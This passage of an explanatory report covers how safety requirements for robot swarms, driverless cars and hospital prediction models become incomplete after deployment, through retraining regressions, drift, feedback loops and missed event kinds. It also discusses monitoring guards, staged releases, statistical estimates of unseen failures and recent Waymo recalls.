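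Some requirements in the second stage apply to each robot, for instance that it travel at less than 0.25 metres a second within 3 metres of a guest. Others apply only to the swarm as a whole. For example, in 1,000 seconds of faultless operation, the robots may together come within 2 metres of a person at most ten times. If each of 20 robots does so twice in that period, the swarm makes 40 approaches, four times its limit, even though no single robot has behaved unusually. Requirements for single robots could not express this limit without fixing the size of the swarm.

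Abeywickrama and Wilson also write separate requirements for operation with faults, such as a tenth of the robots losing all communication or half the robots losing half their wheel motors. A large swarm will usually contain some faulty robots, so requirements that cover only faultless operation would rarely apply.

One of their requirements, which addresses the problem Waymo met two years later, allows only five robots to ask a trained person for help at once. This protects the person from too many requests but doesn't specify what a sixth robot should do. Another requirement is that every robot outside the delivery site move at least once every 100 seconds. If six robots get stuck and none can free itself, the sixth may neither ask for help nor stay where it is. The list needs another rule for this boundary condition.

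The limit of ten approaches in 1,000 seconds may be too strict for the job, since it allows only 36 an hour. If a robot comes within 2 metres of a guest each time it returns a jacket, returning jackets to 500 guests would take about 14 hours. These figures are examples, and a different layout could keep robots and guests apart. Even so, a limit on the whole swarm can clash with the swarm's purpose when each robot's own limits look reasonable.

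A safety expert reviewed the requirements, and the team checked all but one of them in a simulation of its 4 by 4 metre laboratory. A person standing in the middle of that area is within 3 metres of every robot, so the slow speed limit for guests would apply everywhere. The team could learn little from the simulation about how robots speed up and slow down as they move through a crowd, or about jams that form only in a large hall. Swarm behaviour can change with the number of robots and the space they have, so small-scale tests give weaker evidence for a swarm than for a single machine.

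Abeywickrama and Wilson have not yet published a worked example of the whole process, so the cloakroom example shows how to write requirements for a swarm, but not whether a swarm built to those requirements would be safe. They also do not cover robots that learn or adapt individually, which they leave to future work. In a swarm of such robots, a change in one robot's behaviour could alter what its neighbours do, and limits that engineers had checked for the original rules might no longer hold.

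## How change after deployment makes requirements incomplete

Engineers check the limits for a swarm or a car against the system as it is at release. If D, S or R changes later, the argument that R follows from D and S may no longer hold. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023), a study of safety assurance for automated driving, lists the continued validity of a safety argument as a source of uncertainty, because the system, its surroundings and society's view of tolerable risk all evolve.

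### Four kinds of change

| Change | What changes in the formula | Requirement that is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns while in use | The machine's behaviour, so the S that engineers checked no longer describes it | A limit on what learning may alter |
| The developer retrains the model | S, in one step at each release | A limit on cases that used to work and now fail |
| The world drifts | D | A way to notice that D has become false, and a rule for what to do then |
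| People or other machines adapt | D, as a result of what the machine does | A check on how the machine alters the behaviour around it |

A braking detector that adjusts its own threshold is an example of learning in use. Suppose the software raises the threshold slightly whenever the driver presses the accelerator to override a false braking. It receives no corresponding signal when the car misses a pedestrian who steps back in time, so the threshold gradually rises. In the invented test results used earlier, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased misses from 0.5 to 6 per 1,000 encounters, six times the limit. The software followed its written rule at every step, but the requirements didn't set an allowed range for the threshold, such as 0.3 to 0.35.

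Drift can make D false without any change to the car. Suppose a planner is programmed to assume that anyone upright and on foot moves at about 1.5 m/s, so it calculates that a person 8 metres to the side of the car's path will take over five seconds to reach that path. If electric scooters become common, someone standing upright may cover those 8 metres at 20 km/h, in under a second and a half. The detector would still be correct to report a person, and the planner would apply its rule as designed.

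Adaptation makes D false when people change their behaviour in response to the car. In the earlier pedestrian example, D included the assumption that nobody steps out when a car is closer than 25 metres. If people learn that driverless cars always stop, some will start to step out at 18 metres. The car needs 21 metres to stop, so it hits them at a little over 20 km/h. The assumption was true at release but became false because the car met its specification so reliably.

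R changes more slowly, usually because the public or a regulator comes to expect more. A machine that could revise its own goals would change R too. Burton and McDermid argue against using such machines for safety-related tasks in open and changing environments, because someone would have to show that each new goal was appropriate.

### When a better model fails on old cases

Suppose a developer retrains a model and tests the old and new versions on the same 1,000 cases.

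| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Across 1,000 cases, the new release lowers the error rate from 10 per cent to 8 per cent, because 5 per cent of cases are newly right and 3 per cent are newly wrong. A requirement that the error rate must not rise would allow this release even if all 30 newly wrong cases involved wheelchair users at dusk.

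Cases that only the new model gets wrong matter disproportionately, because engineers design the rest of the system around the old model's mistakes. In the earlier example, a thermal camera had to detect at least five of every six people whom the ordinary camera missed. Out of 10,000 encounters, the ordinary camera missed 60 people, the thermal camera caught 50 of them, and the car missed 10, which was exactly the limit. A retrained camera might miss only 50 people, 30 from the original 60 and 20 new ones. If the thermal camera catches five-sixths of the 30 but only half of the 20, the car misses 5 + 10 = 15 people, which is over the limit even though the retrained camera misses fewer people than the old one.

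*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) named such newly wrong cases "negative flips". In software engineering, a regression is the loss of something that used to work. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) distinguishes regression from forgetting, which is a fall in average performance on older data. A model can therefore regress on particular cases even if its average performance on older data has not fallen.

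Retraining a model introduces new errors even when no change is intended. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values. Both were right on 78.3 per cent of test images, but they differed on 10.4 per cent. If gains and losses were equal, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on 5.2 per cent of images. Keeping the old training data doesn't prevent this. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that training from scratch on old and new data together improves accuracy but produces a high rate of new errors.

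### Regressions in released language models

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured regressions in successive releases of open language models. Their regression rates are shares of the answers the old version got right, so they are higher than shares of all cases would be.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Right answers lost |
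|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MBPP (programming) | +2.8 | 40 of 296 (14%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (3%) |

The multiple-choice figures probably overstate how much ability the models lost, since some of the old right answers were lucky guesses. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and ran without a separate reasoning phase, so larger current systems may regress less. But the table shows that a rise in accuracy is a poor guide to the number of losses. Average accuracy can rise by about the same amount after two updates to the same model family, or on two tests of the same update, while the share of old successes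 lost differs widely.

Sheng and Lu found no single warning sign that predicted, across all tasks and updates, which correct answers an update would lose. For the Qwen3 update, the old model's uncertainty worked fairly well on MMLU-Pro, where the model was less confident in a lost answer than in a kept one about 81 per cent of the time. On HumanEval, a programming test, the figure was 45 per cent, slightly worse than chance.

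Accuracy tests can also miss a regression. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates after which the model still classifies an image correctly, but an attacker can make it fail with a small alteration that the old model withstood. A test set of unaltered images would show no difference.

### A limit on newly wrong cases

The missing requirement can be a cap on the share of newly wrong cases. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that trains the new model with this share constrained to be zero or at most a fixed constant. For a pedestrian detector, the requirement might be that at most 0.5 per cent of all cases are newly wrong, and that none of these come from a list of known hazardous scenes.

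Such a cap clashes with the requirement to improve. As Yan and colleagues point out, a developer can always avoid new errors by shipping the old model again. Their method, focal distillation, penalises the new model during training when its output differs from the old model's, with extra weight on cases the old model got right. In a test where the old and new models had the same network design, it cut newly wrong images from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent and raised the overall error rate only slightly, from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent. But 2.35 per cent is still almost five times the cap suggested above.

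Averaging the outputs of many networks did better, with 1.70 per cent newly wrong and a lower error rate, but it needed about 16 times as many parameters. A car with limited computing power might process images too slowly as a result. A simpler remedy, which gave more weight to the old successes in training, helped slightly on one set of images and made things worse on another.

A cap on regressions also depends on accurate labels. If a picture is mislabelled and the old model's output matched that label, a correct answer from the new model counts as a regression. Engineers therefore need a way to waive individual cases and a rule about who may do so.

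### An alarm that prevents what it predicts

Retraining causes a different problem when the model has influenced the new data. For example, a hospital alarm might flag any group of patients whose predicted risk of deteriorating is 30 per cent or more. Of 100 flagged patients, 60 would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 40 of those deteriorations, so the hospital records only 20.

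A developer who retrains on these records gets a model that predicts a 20 per cent risk for such patients. That is below the 30 per cent threshold, so the alarm does not sound. If doctors treat only flagged patients, 60 of the next 100 such patients deteriorate. The prediction of 20 per cent was correct for patients who receive treatment, but the hospital uses it to decide whom to treat.

The next retraining, on records from the silent period, would restore the risk to 60 per cent and switch the alarm back on. The hospital would then alternate between periods of treatment and periods in which it fails to save 40 patients in every 100. Mixing in the old records only delays this. With one batch of 100 untreated patients and n batches of 100 treated ones, the model learns a risk of

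(60 + 20n) / (n + 1) per cent

This is 40 per cent after one treated batch, exactly 30 after three and 28 after four, when the alarm falls silent.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call this kind of alarm a victim of its own success. They warn that hospitals may abandon it even if nobody retrains the model, because it seems to overestimate risk. In the example, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate falls from 60 per cent to 20 per cent, although the model has not changed. A useless alarm that flagged patients whose risk had always been low could produce the same 20 per cent.

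The opposite loop makes a harmful model look accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a model predicts that patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant have a 9 per cent chance of survival, and the hospital offers ECMO only when the predicted chance is above 10 per cent. These patients die without ECMO. After retraining, the model predicts that such patients have no chance of survival. Better ECMO equipment might by then have saved some of them, but the records can't show this because none of them received it.

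*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies which models cause harm in this way while their measured performance stays good. It also finds that a fall in a model's measured ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that the model is helping. A requirement to withdraw any model whose accuracy falls would therefore remove the useful alarm and leave the ECMO rule in use.

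### Measuring what would have happened

The missing requirement is to judge and retrain such a model on what would have happened without its influence. In the example, the developer has to add back the 40 patients whom the alarm saved, which gives (20 + 40) / 100 = 60 per cent. Finding those 40 is hard because nobody can see which treated patients would otherwise have deteriorated.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, use the effect of treatment to estimate how many deteriorations an alarm prevents. Suppose treatment prevents deterioration in 40 of every 100 patients who receive it, and doctors on a ward treated 50 patients before the alarm was introduced and 150 in a similar period afterwards. Treatment prevented 20 deteriorations in the first period and 60 in the second, so the estimate for the alarm is 40.

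To show the scale of the problem, Ansari and colleagues took a published risk model and altered patients' records as if doctors had responded to its alerts. Measured performance fell markedly as treatment became more frequent and more effective, even though the model did not change. In further simulations, their corrected estimates were close to the true figures. But the correction relies on a good estimate of the treatment's effect. Getting one requires that no unrecorded factor influences both who gets treated and who recovers, which cannot be tested from the records alone.

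A randomised trial avoids the assumption but can harm patients. If the hospital withheld the alarm for a random 10 of every 100 patients the model would flag, about 6 of the 10 would deteriorate, and treatment would have saved 4 of those 6. Ansari and colleagues note that withholding becomes harder to defend once doctors rely on the tool. The requirement to keep valid evidence then clashes with the requirement to treat. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole units or hospitals, but such trials can take years, during which the model may go out of date.

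They also describe models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. For the flagged group, such a model would predict a risk of 60 per cent without treatment and 20 per cent with it, and the alarm could respond to the difference. Retraining on treated patients would then not silence the alarm, if the model had correctly separated the effect of the treatment from other influences on the outcome.

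The evidence for these loops consists mainly of argument and simulation. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate both kinds of loop with hypothetical patients, and Ansari and colleagues simulate the doctors' responses. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* notes that researchers have developed and tested updating methods mostly on research databases, and so rarely on data that a working tool has altered. The arithmetic makes the loop hard to avoid wherever doctors act effectively on an alarm and developers retrain on the results, but it is much less clear how often both happen in hospitals.

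### When people get used to the machine

People's habits can change even when nobody retrains the model. *Cyberism Perception–Interaction Layer*, a framework for systems that sense human behaviour, gives the example of a driver who receives many needless warnings and later ignores them or turns them off.

An update that improves a car's hazard detector can make the car less safe. Suppose a warning system detects 90 per cent of hazards and drivers react to 90 per cent of its warnings, so they respond to 81 per cent of hazards. An update raises detection to 98 per cent but also increases false warnings, and after a few months drivers react to only 70 per cent of warnings. They now respond to about 69 per cent of hazards. A test in the week after the update would have shown an improvement, because drivers would not yet have begun to ignore more warnings.

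The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* shows how engineers can write requirements for change after deployment. Its example is an infusion pump that controls the dose of a drug in intensive care. Staff must keep their core clinical skills so they can take over if the pump fails, and their training must address over-reliance. The pump must show staff what it is doing without causing alert fatigue. The hospital should introduce it gradually, starting with low-risk uses.

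These requirements can also clash. When several patients become unstable on the same night, keeping staff informed about every change of dose means sending a stream of alerts. To keep up their manual skills, staff must sometimes set doses by hand, even if the pump would do it more accurately. York proposes to check such requirements through interviews and simulation. That is a reasonable way to find them, but a one-day simulation does not show how a nurse will behave after six months of getting used to the pump.

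### Adelard's guards

Since nobody can foresee every change, engineers also build systems that respond to change as it happens. The safety case templates by Bloomfield and colleagues at Adelard include an architecture in which guards monitor a learned component and trigger a recovery action, such as slowing down, stopping or returning to the starting point.

| Guard | What it checks | Example | What it can miss |
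|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether conditions resemble those the system was built for | A light sensor detects that it is too dark for a drone to fly | Subtle differences that no single sensor shows |
| Health | Whether the model's output is stable | Software slightly alters the most influential parts of an input and counts how often the answer stays the same | Unfamiliar scenes on which the model is consistently wrong |
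| Behaviour | Whether inputs and outputs stay within permitted limits | The car may not exceed a lower top speed in bad weather | Wrong outputs that lie within the limits |

The guards cover different failures, so Bloomfield and colleagues advise against relying on the health guard alone. They also ask developers to check whether the guards and the learned component depend on the same input. If a guard and the learned component share a camera, dirt on the lens may disable both.

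Each guard needs its own requirements, including how quickly it must respond and how often it may be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues list guards that are too sensitive or not sensitive enough as causes of unsafe behaviour in the wider system. A car that slows sharply whenever a scene looks unfamiliar may be hit from behind. The first snowfall of the winter could also trigger the guard in every car in a city at once, much as the power cut in San Francisco made Waymo's cars send requests for help at the same time.

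Guards also go out of date. Suppose a developer retrains a detector to recognise people on electric scooters, but the environment guard still compares each scene with the old training data. The detector now finds the rider, but the guard rejects the scene as unfamiliar. Some guards use a confidence score that the network has learned to give, and Bloomfield and colleagues note that these guards need a new threshold whenever the model changes. A fixed guard provides a steady check on a changing model but may become wrong, and updating it with the model may cause it to share the model's mistakes. The developer therefore needs a requirement to test the guard and the model together for each release.

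*Multimodal Abstention* addresses a similar problem for models that answer questions about images. It lets a finished model decline to answer, which can also suppress correct answers. The method therefore sets the threshold for declining based on how many correct answers are lost on held-out images. An engineer could set a guard's threshold the same way, by capping how many correct detections it may reject.

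### Approving and testing a change

Bloomfield and colleagues also provide a template for adaptation, in which the developer shows that the agreed changes are adequate, that engineers have implemented and deployed them correctly, and that the organisation can handle further change. The time scales range from an immediate response to a failed part or an attack, through security updates, to slow changes in law. They suggest continuous monitoring and agreed ranges for parameters when a system changes too often for anyone to review each change.

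A range suits a threshold because an engineer can test the car at both ends of it. It is much less useful for a neural network's millions of internal weights, since small changes to many weights can alter the output in ways that no one can predict by inspecting them. The limits for a network have to apply to its behaviour, such as its results on a fixed set of scenes after every update.

For retrained components, Bloomfield and colleagues expect regression tests to show that the new version has "the same level of performance as the old version". If this means only average performance, it would allow the release with 30 newly wrong cases in 1,000. The tests should also compare the versions case by case and include every known accident. Uber's re-run of the Tempe data was a test of this kind for one case. A developer should repeat it at each later release, because the next retraining could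 undo the fix.

A fixed set of tests becomes less informative over time, because developers who see each release's results will tend to choose models that pass, and because the set will represent new conditions less and less well. Developers need to add new cases and keep the old ones, which makes the cap on regressions harder to meet with every release.

### Staged release and mixed fleets

Because tests will miss some effects of a change, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend releasing it to a few systems first. Hospitals can begin with a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions that staff don't see. *DEPLOYR*, a framework for running models inside electronic medical records, did this with 12 models that predict laboratory results. The models generally scored several percentage points lower than they had on historical data, so D was partly false on the first day. Possible causes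 include drift and information that was in the historical database but not available to the live system in time.

Doctors don't see the model's predictions in a silent trial, so the predictions can't influence the recorded outcomes. For the same reason, the trial can't show whether doctors will come to rely on the model or ignore it. Testing that requires a further stage in which doctors see the predictions, which can then influence the outcomes again.

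During a staged release to a fleet of cars, old and new software versions share the road. Bloomfield and colleagues require a process to ensure that they interact safely. Suppose two driverless cars meet on a narrow hill. The old version makes the car nearer to a passing place reverse, while the new version makes the car going downhill reverse. Either rule works if both cars follow it. But if a car running the old version is coming down and is farther from a passing place than a car running the new version coming up, each waits for the other to reverse.

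The early stages of a release also provide little evidence about the final fleet. If cars meet at random and a share p of them has the new version, a share p² of meetings involves two updated cars and 2p(1 − p) involves only one.

| Share of fleet with the new version | Old meets old | Mixed | New meets new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

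When 10 per cent of cars have the new release, the developer learns mainly how they interact with cars that don't. A standstill that happens only when two updated cars meet will hardly ever occur until the release is well advanced. The release plan therefore needs to specify how many meetings of each kind the developer must observe, in simulation if not on the road, before moving to the next stage.

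Keeping the old version for some requests can also help. Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10 per cent of requests that seemed most likely to regress back to the old language model. In one of three trials, this repaired 29 per cent of the regressions and raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, though there were only 17 regressions. In the other two, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, because the old model also got some requests wrong that the new one would have got right.

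### Freezing the model or updating it

A developer could avoid many of these problems by never changing the model after release. The safety evidence would then always apply to the model in use, with no regressions, mixed versions, or retraining on records that the model had distorted. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that traditional regulation of medical technology also assumes a fixed product.

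Freezing a model doesn't stop the world around it from changing. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that patients, treatments and methods of measurement all change, so every prediction model has an expiry date, though usually nobody has stated it. People can also adapt to a model that is frozen. Bloomfield and colleagues ask developers to weigh the risk of an update against the risk of leaving the system as it is, which may be greater if someone has found a critical flaw.

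Evidence from emergency departments suggests that a model can perform worse if it is not retrained after deployment. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on records from 2018 to 2023. Without retraining, the model gave a patient who was later admitted a higher predicted risk than one who was not 87.5 per cent of the time. The figure was 89.3 per cent when the model was retrained every six months and 89.2 per cent when it was retrained every three.

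On that measure, freezing the model did little harm, and retraining it four times a year was no better than retraining it twice. But the hospital also needs to know how many beds to prepare. The frozen model's average daily error rose from almost zero beds on its training data to 7.4 beds in the later years. Some of that rise was to be expected, since developers fit a model to its training data, but a hospital that monitored only how well the model ranked patients would have missed it. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022, so a review every five years could have come too late.

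The study used historical records, and no one had acted on the model's predictions, so retraining could not create a feedback loop. Retraining can also teach a model changes that have nothing to do with patients. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that predicted risks for delirium and sepsis matched recorded cases less closely over time. It suggests, but did not test, that hospitals had changed how they assign diagnosis codes at discharge. If so, a retrained model would learn the new coding practice, and its alarm threshold would mean something different for the same patient.

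Developers can update a model without letting it change continuously. They can freeze each version, monitor the conditions that D describes, and release a new version when those conditions change or someone finds a flaw. This approach keeps most of the advantages of a fixed product, and medical regulators can approve some planned changes in advance. It is too slow only where a system must adjust within hours, for example to a sensor that is gradually losing accuracy. The case for continuous learning is stronger there, because engineers can restrict it to a few parameters with tested ranges.

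A schedule alone is a poor basis for deciding when to release an updated model. Retraining the hospital alarm every six months without recording which patients were treated because of the alarm would do more harm than leaving the model unchanged. With those records, the same schedule could keep the alarm accurate as patients and treatments change.

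## How missing requirements are estimated and found in operation

Field records help developers decide when to update a model. They also contain events that no requirement covers, which developers can use to estimate roughly how often more such events will occur.

### The chance of something new

Suppose a fleet has logged 5,000 events in which a car behaved unexpectedly, and engineers have sorted them into kinds, such as "stopped for steam from a manhole". Forty of the kinds have occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised for wartime codebreaking and I. J. Good published in 1953, gives the chance that the next event will be of an unseen kind:

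kinds seen once / all events = 40 / 5,000 = 0.8 per cent

We can see why this works by setting aside each of the 5,000 events in turn and checking whether the other 4,999 include one of the same kind. For 40 events they don't, so 0.8 per cent of the events are new compared with the rest. The engineers should therefore expect about one new kind in the next 125 events.

The estimate does not give the number of unseen kinds of event. In each of the two hypothetical fleets below, about 40 kinds would have appeared exactly once in the first 5,000 events.

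| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen kinds | 80 | 8,000 |
| Share of events that each kind makes up | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Chance that the next event is new | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| New kinds found in 50,000 further events | 79 | 390 |
| Chance that the next event is new after that | 0.005% | 0.76% |

Fleet A's engineers can find nearly all the gaps by continuing to collect events, but Fleet B's engineers make almost no progress this way. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns of Fleet B's situation, in which the events that expose gaps have a "heavy tail" of many rare kinds. Finding enough of them may be impractical, even if all the evidence on known hazards suggests that the car is safe enough.

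The estimate also depends on how engineers sort the events. If they merge "wheelchair user at dusk" with "wheelchair user in rain", each seen once, the result is one kind seen twice, and the number of kinds seen once falls from 40 to 38. A developer could therefore lower the estimate just by using broader categories.

### Distance without a harmful event

A different calculation applies when a harmful event has never happened. If such events occur at a constant rate of r per kilometre, the chance of having none in n kilometres is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3, so after n kilometres without an event, the 95 per cent upper bound on r is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For example, after three million kilometres without an event, the upper bound is about one event per million kilometres.

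Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, show how an example in the road vehicle standard ISO 21448 uses the same calculation to set a test distance:

distance = −ln(α) / A

Here A is the highest acceptable rate, and α is the chance of passing a car that exceeds it. At α = 5 per cent, the distance is 3/A. For example, an emergency braking system might brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. Engineers set A from traffic statistics, so that the system brakes falsely no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If that were once per million kilometres, the system would have to drive three million kilometres without braking falsely.

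A good system can easily fail this test. If its true rate were a third of the limit, it would average one false braking in three million kilometres, so it would have only a 37 per cent chance of having none. A single false braking means failure, and the engineers can't then extend the test, because that would give unsafe systems extra chances to pass. They could decide in advance to allow one false braking, but the distance would then rise to about 4.7 million kilometres.

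The standard lets engineers shorten the test by accounting for how often false braking leads to harm. They estimate how often another vehicle is close behind, how often its driver cannot avoid a collision, and how often the collision is severe enough to count. If only one false braking in ten does harm, the acceptable rate of false braking is ten times higher and the test distance falls to 300,000 kilometres. But an error in any of the three estimates carries over directly into the calculated distance. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the distance and found that all had shortcomings and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

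Testing for rare harms requires very long distances. People die on US roads at a rate of roughly one per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a death to support a claim that it does no worse. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. At that rate, driving 300 million miles would take nearly three years.

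### When the count has to start again

Both calculations assume that events are independent and that the future will resemble the period in which they were collected. A citywide power cut violates the first assumption because it can cause thousands of events at once. Changes in behaviour violate the second. A retrained model, or pedestrians who have learned to step out in front of driverless cars, can produce events that were impossible before.

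Miles driven before a software update can't reveal a fault that the update introduces. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. If they had never driven past a stopped school bus in that distance, the rule of three would have put the rate below one per 33 million miles, or fewer than 0.5 expected events over the next seven weeks. But a release in August changed the software, and Waymo later linked 12 police citations over about seven weeks to the behaviour that the release caused.

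A developer that drives as many miles as Waymo and releases new software every six weeks collects only 12 million miles per version. If no harmful events occur in those miles, the developer can claim a rate of at most one per 4 million miles. Statisticians have proposed ways to carry evidence over from one version to the next, but these assume that the new version is an improvement, which may be false if the update has an unnoticed side effect.

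Neither figure measures severity. Good–Turing counts a new kind of event the same way whether it is a needless stop or a death. The rule of three applies to whatever engineers choose to count, so they need a separate calculation for each level of harm. The type of error also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied records that show when software failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

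### From an event to a new requirement

The estimates indicate how much may be missing, but engineers have to examine events to learn what is missing. They detect and classify an event, work out whether the error was in D, S or R, revise that part, check the revision for new clashes and test again.

Crashes are easy to detect because the car's sensors register the impact. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything produces no such signal, so somebody has to search the recordings for that behaviour or hear about it from a witness.

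Classifying an event is harder when the car has intervened. If a monitor makes the car brake and nobody is hurt, the braking may have prevented a collision or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts can reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, but the result depends on how they model the other road users.

Engineers can then find the fault in the requirements by asking four questions in order.

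1. Did the event break R? If it didn't but the outcome was still unacceptable, R is incomplete.
2. If it did, was D true at the time? If not, the engineers have to correct D or keep the car away from places where it is false.
3. If D was true, did the car meet S? If not, the requirement was known and the car failed to meet it.
4. If the car met S and D was true, S is too weak to guarantee R.

One event is often not enough to determine whether a learned component exceeds its allowed failure rate. If a detector may miss 1 in 1,000 encounters, a single miss is compatible with that limit, so engineers need many more encounters to tell whether it misses too often.

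The first response to a fault in S need not be a change to S. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down but not stop. The gap was therefore in how the cars responded to the water, not in detecting it. Waymo did not yet have a final software fix. In the meantime, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps, according to NHTSA's (2026) acknowledgement of the recall. Narrowing the operating conditions is quick, but it requires the company to know where and when roads will flood.

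Engineers need to check revised requirements for clashes, just as they do the original ones. For example, they might add a rule that a car must never move while a school bus has its stop arm out. If an ambulance came up behind the car, this rule would clash with the duty to let it through.

Retesting should include the original event, earlier events that the change might bring back, and variations on these events. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026), one language model writes test scenarios and another criticises them before they run in a simulator. The researchers then group the results to find the conditions that trigger failures. This can extend a test beyond the single case a company already knows. Uber's and Cruise's re-runs were weak because they covered only that case.

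Restricting operation, looking for the causes of a fault and fixing them can still leave related gaps. In 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving after problems around construction zones, looked for the causes, and decided on a recall on 8 June. It began updating its cars on 16 June and returning them to freeways on 25 June, according to its report to NHTSA (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes. The other recall that day concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The two freeway faults may have different causes, but testing the June fix on different types of closure might have found both.

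### Treating failures as obstacles

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, turn this path into a framework called REAL. It treats each failure of a learned component as a sign of an obstacle, a condition that prevents the system from achieving a goal that people have set for it. In symbols, O is an obstacle if

D, S ⊨ O and O ⇒ ¬R

Here D describes a particular scene, such as a child crossing in fog. If S leads to O in that scene and O rules out R, the engineers have to change something. They can change S by adding data, adjusting the model or redesigning the software around it. They can also make R more precise or state the limits of D more clearly. They then search for failures again.

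The search uses a grammar, a set of rules for combining pedestrians, weather and behaviour into scenes. A program runs the scenes in a simulator and favours those in which the car breaks a requirement. Engineers discard failures in scenes outside the intended operating conditions, such as extreme fog, and group the rest by cause. Discarding such failures makes sense in a simulator, which can produce absurd scenes, but it would be risky for events from real roads. A car that fails in extreme fog on a real road can evidently end up in such conditions, so it needs a requirement to recognise the fog in time.

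Bennaceur and colleagues tried REAL on a simulated braking system with a pedestrian detector trained on COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs. The detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. The researchers then compared several changes.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Use a larger detector | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
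| Retrain with 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians | Collisions in scenes that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Retrain with 50 examples of failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and failures with children and in fog remained |
| Brake in proportion from 30% confidence and fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

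The researchers also rewrote the requirements to include limits on visibility, delay and confidence. This made the claims about the car narrower and more precise.

The improvements are large, but the evidence is limited. With 2 collisions in 25 runs, the true collision rate could plausibly be from 1 to 26 per cent. The 1,000 examples came from a dataset made with the same simulator as the tests, so the detector may have learned what simulated children look like, and it is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to real streets. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger detector's late braking to its extra processing time, but something else probably contributed, because the extra time was only 1.6 milliseconds per image, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 centimetres.

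One revision in the study, which changed the model and its thresholds, reduced the number of missed children but increased unnecessary braking. Bennaceur and colleagues accept that repeated revisions may never settle, and that the search cannot find failures outside the scenes its grammar describes. They also note that their results do not separate the effect of REAL from that of ordinary repairs such as retraining. REAL itself contributes a record that links each repair to the requirement or assumption that failed.

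### Safety performance indicators

An event can lead to a new requirement only if someone notices that a claim in the safety case has become false. A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a safety-case claim, with a threshold that shows when the claim no longer holds. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires developers to use these indicators and act on violations, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*.

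For example, a safety case might claim that a car passes a stopped school bus in at most 1 of 10,000 encounters. The indicator would be the share of encounters in which a car passes the bus. If the claim were true, the chance of five or more passings in 10,000 encounters would be only about 0.4 per cent, so engineers should reject the claim if they see five, even if nobody was hurt. They would not find the problem by tracking total crashes per mile, because passing a bus rarely causes a crash.

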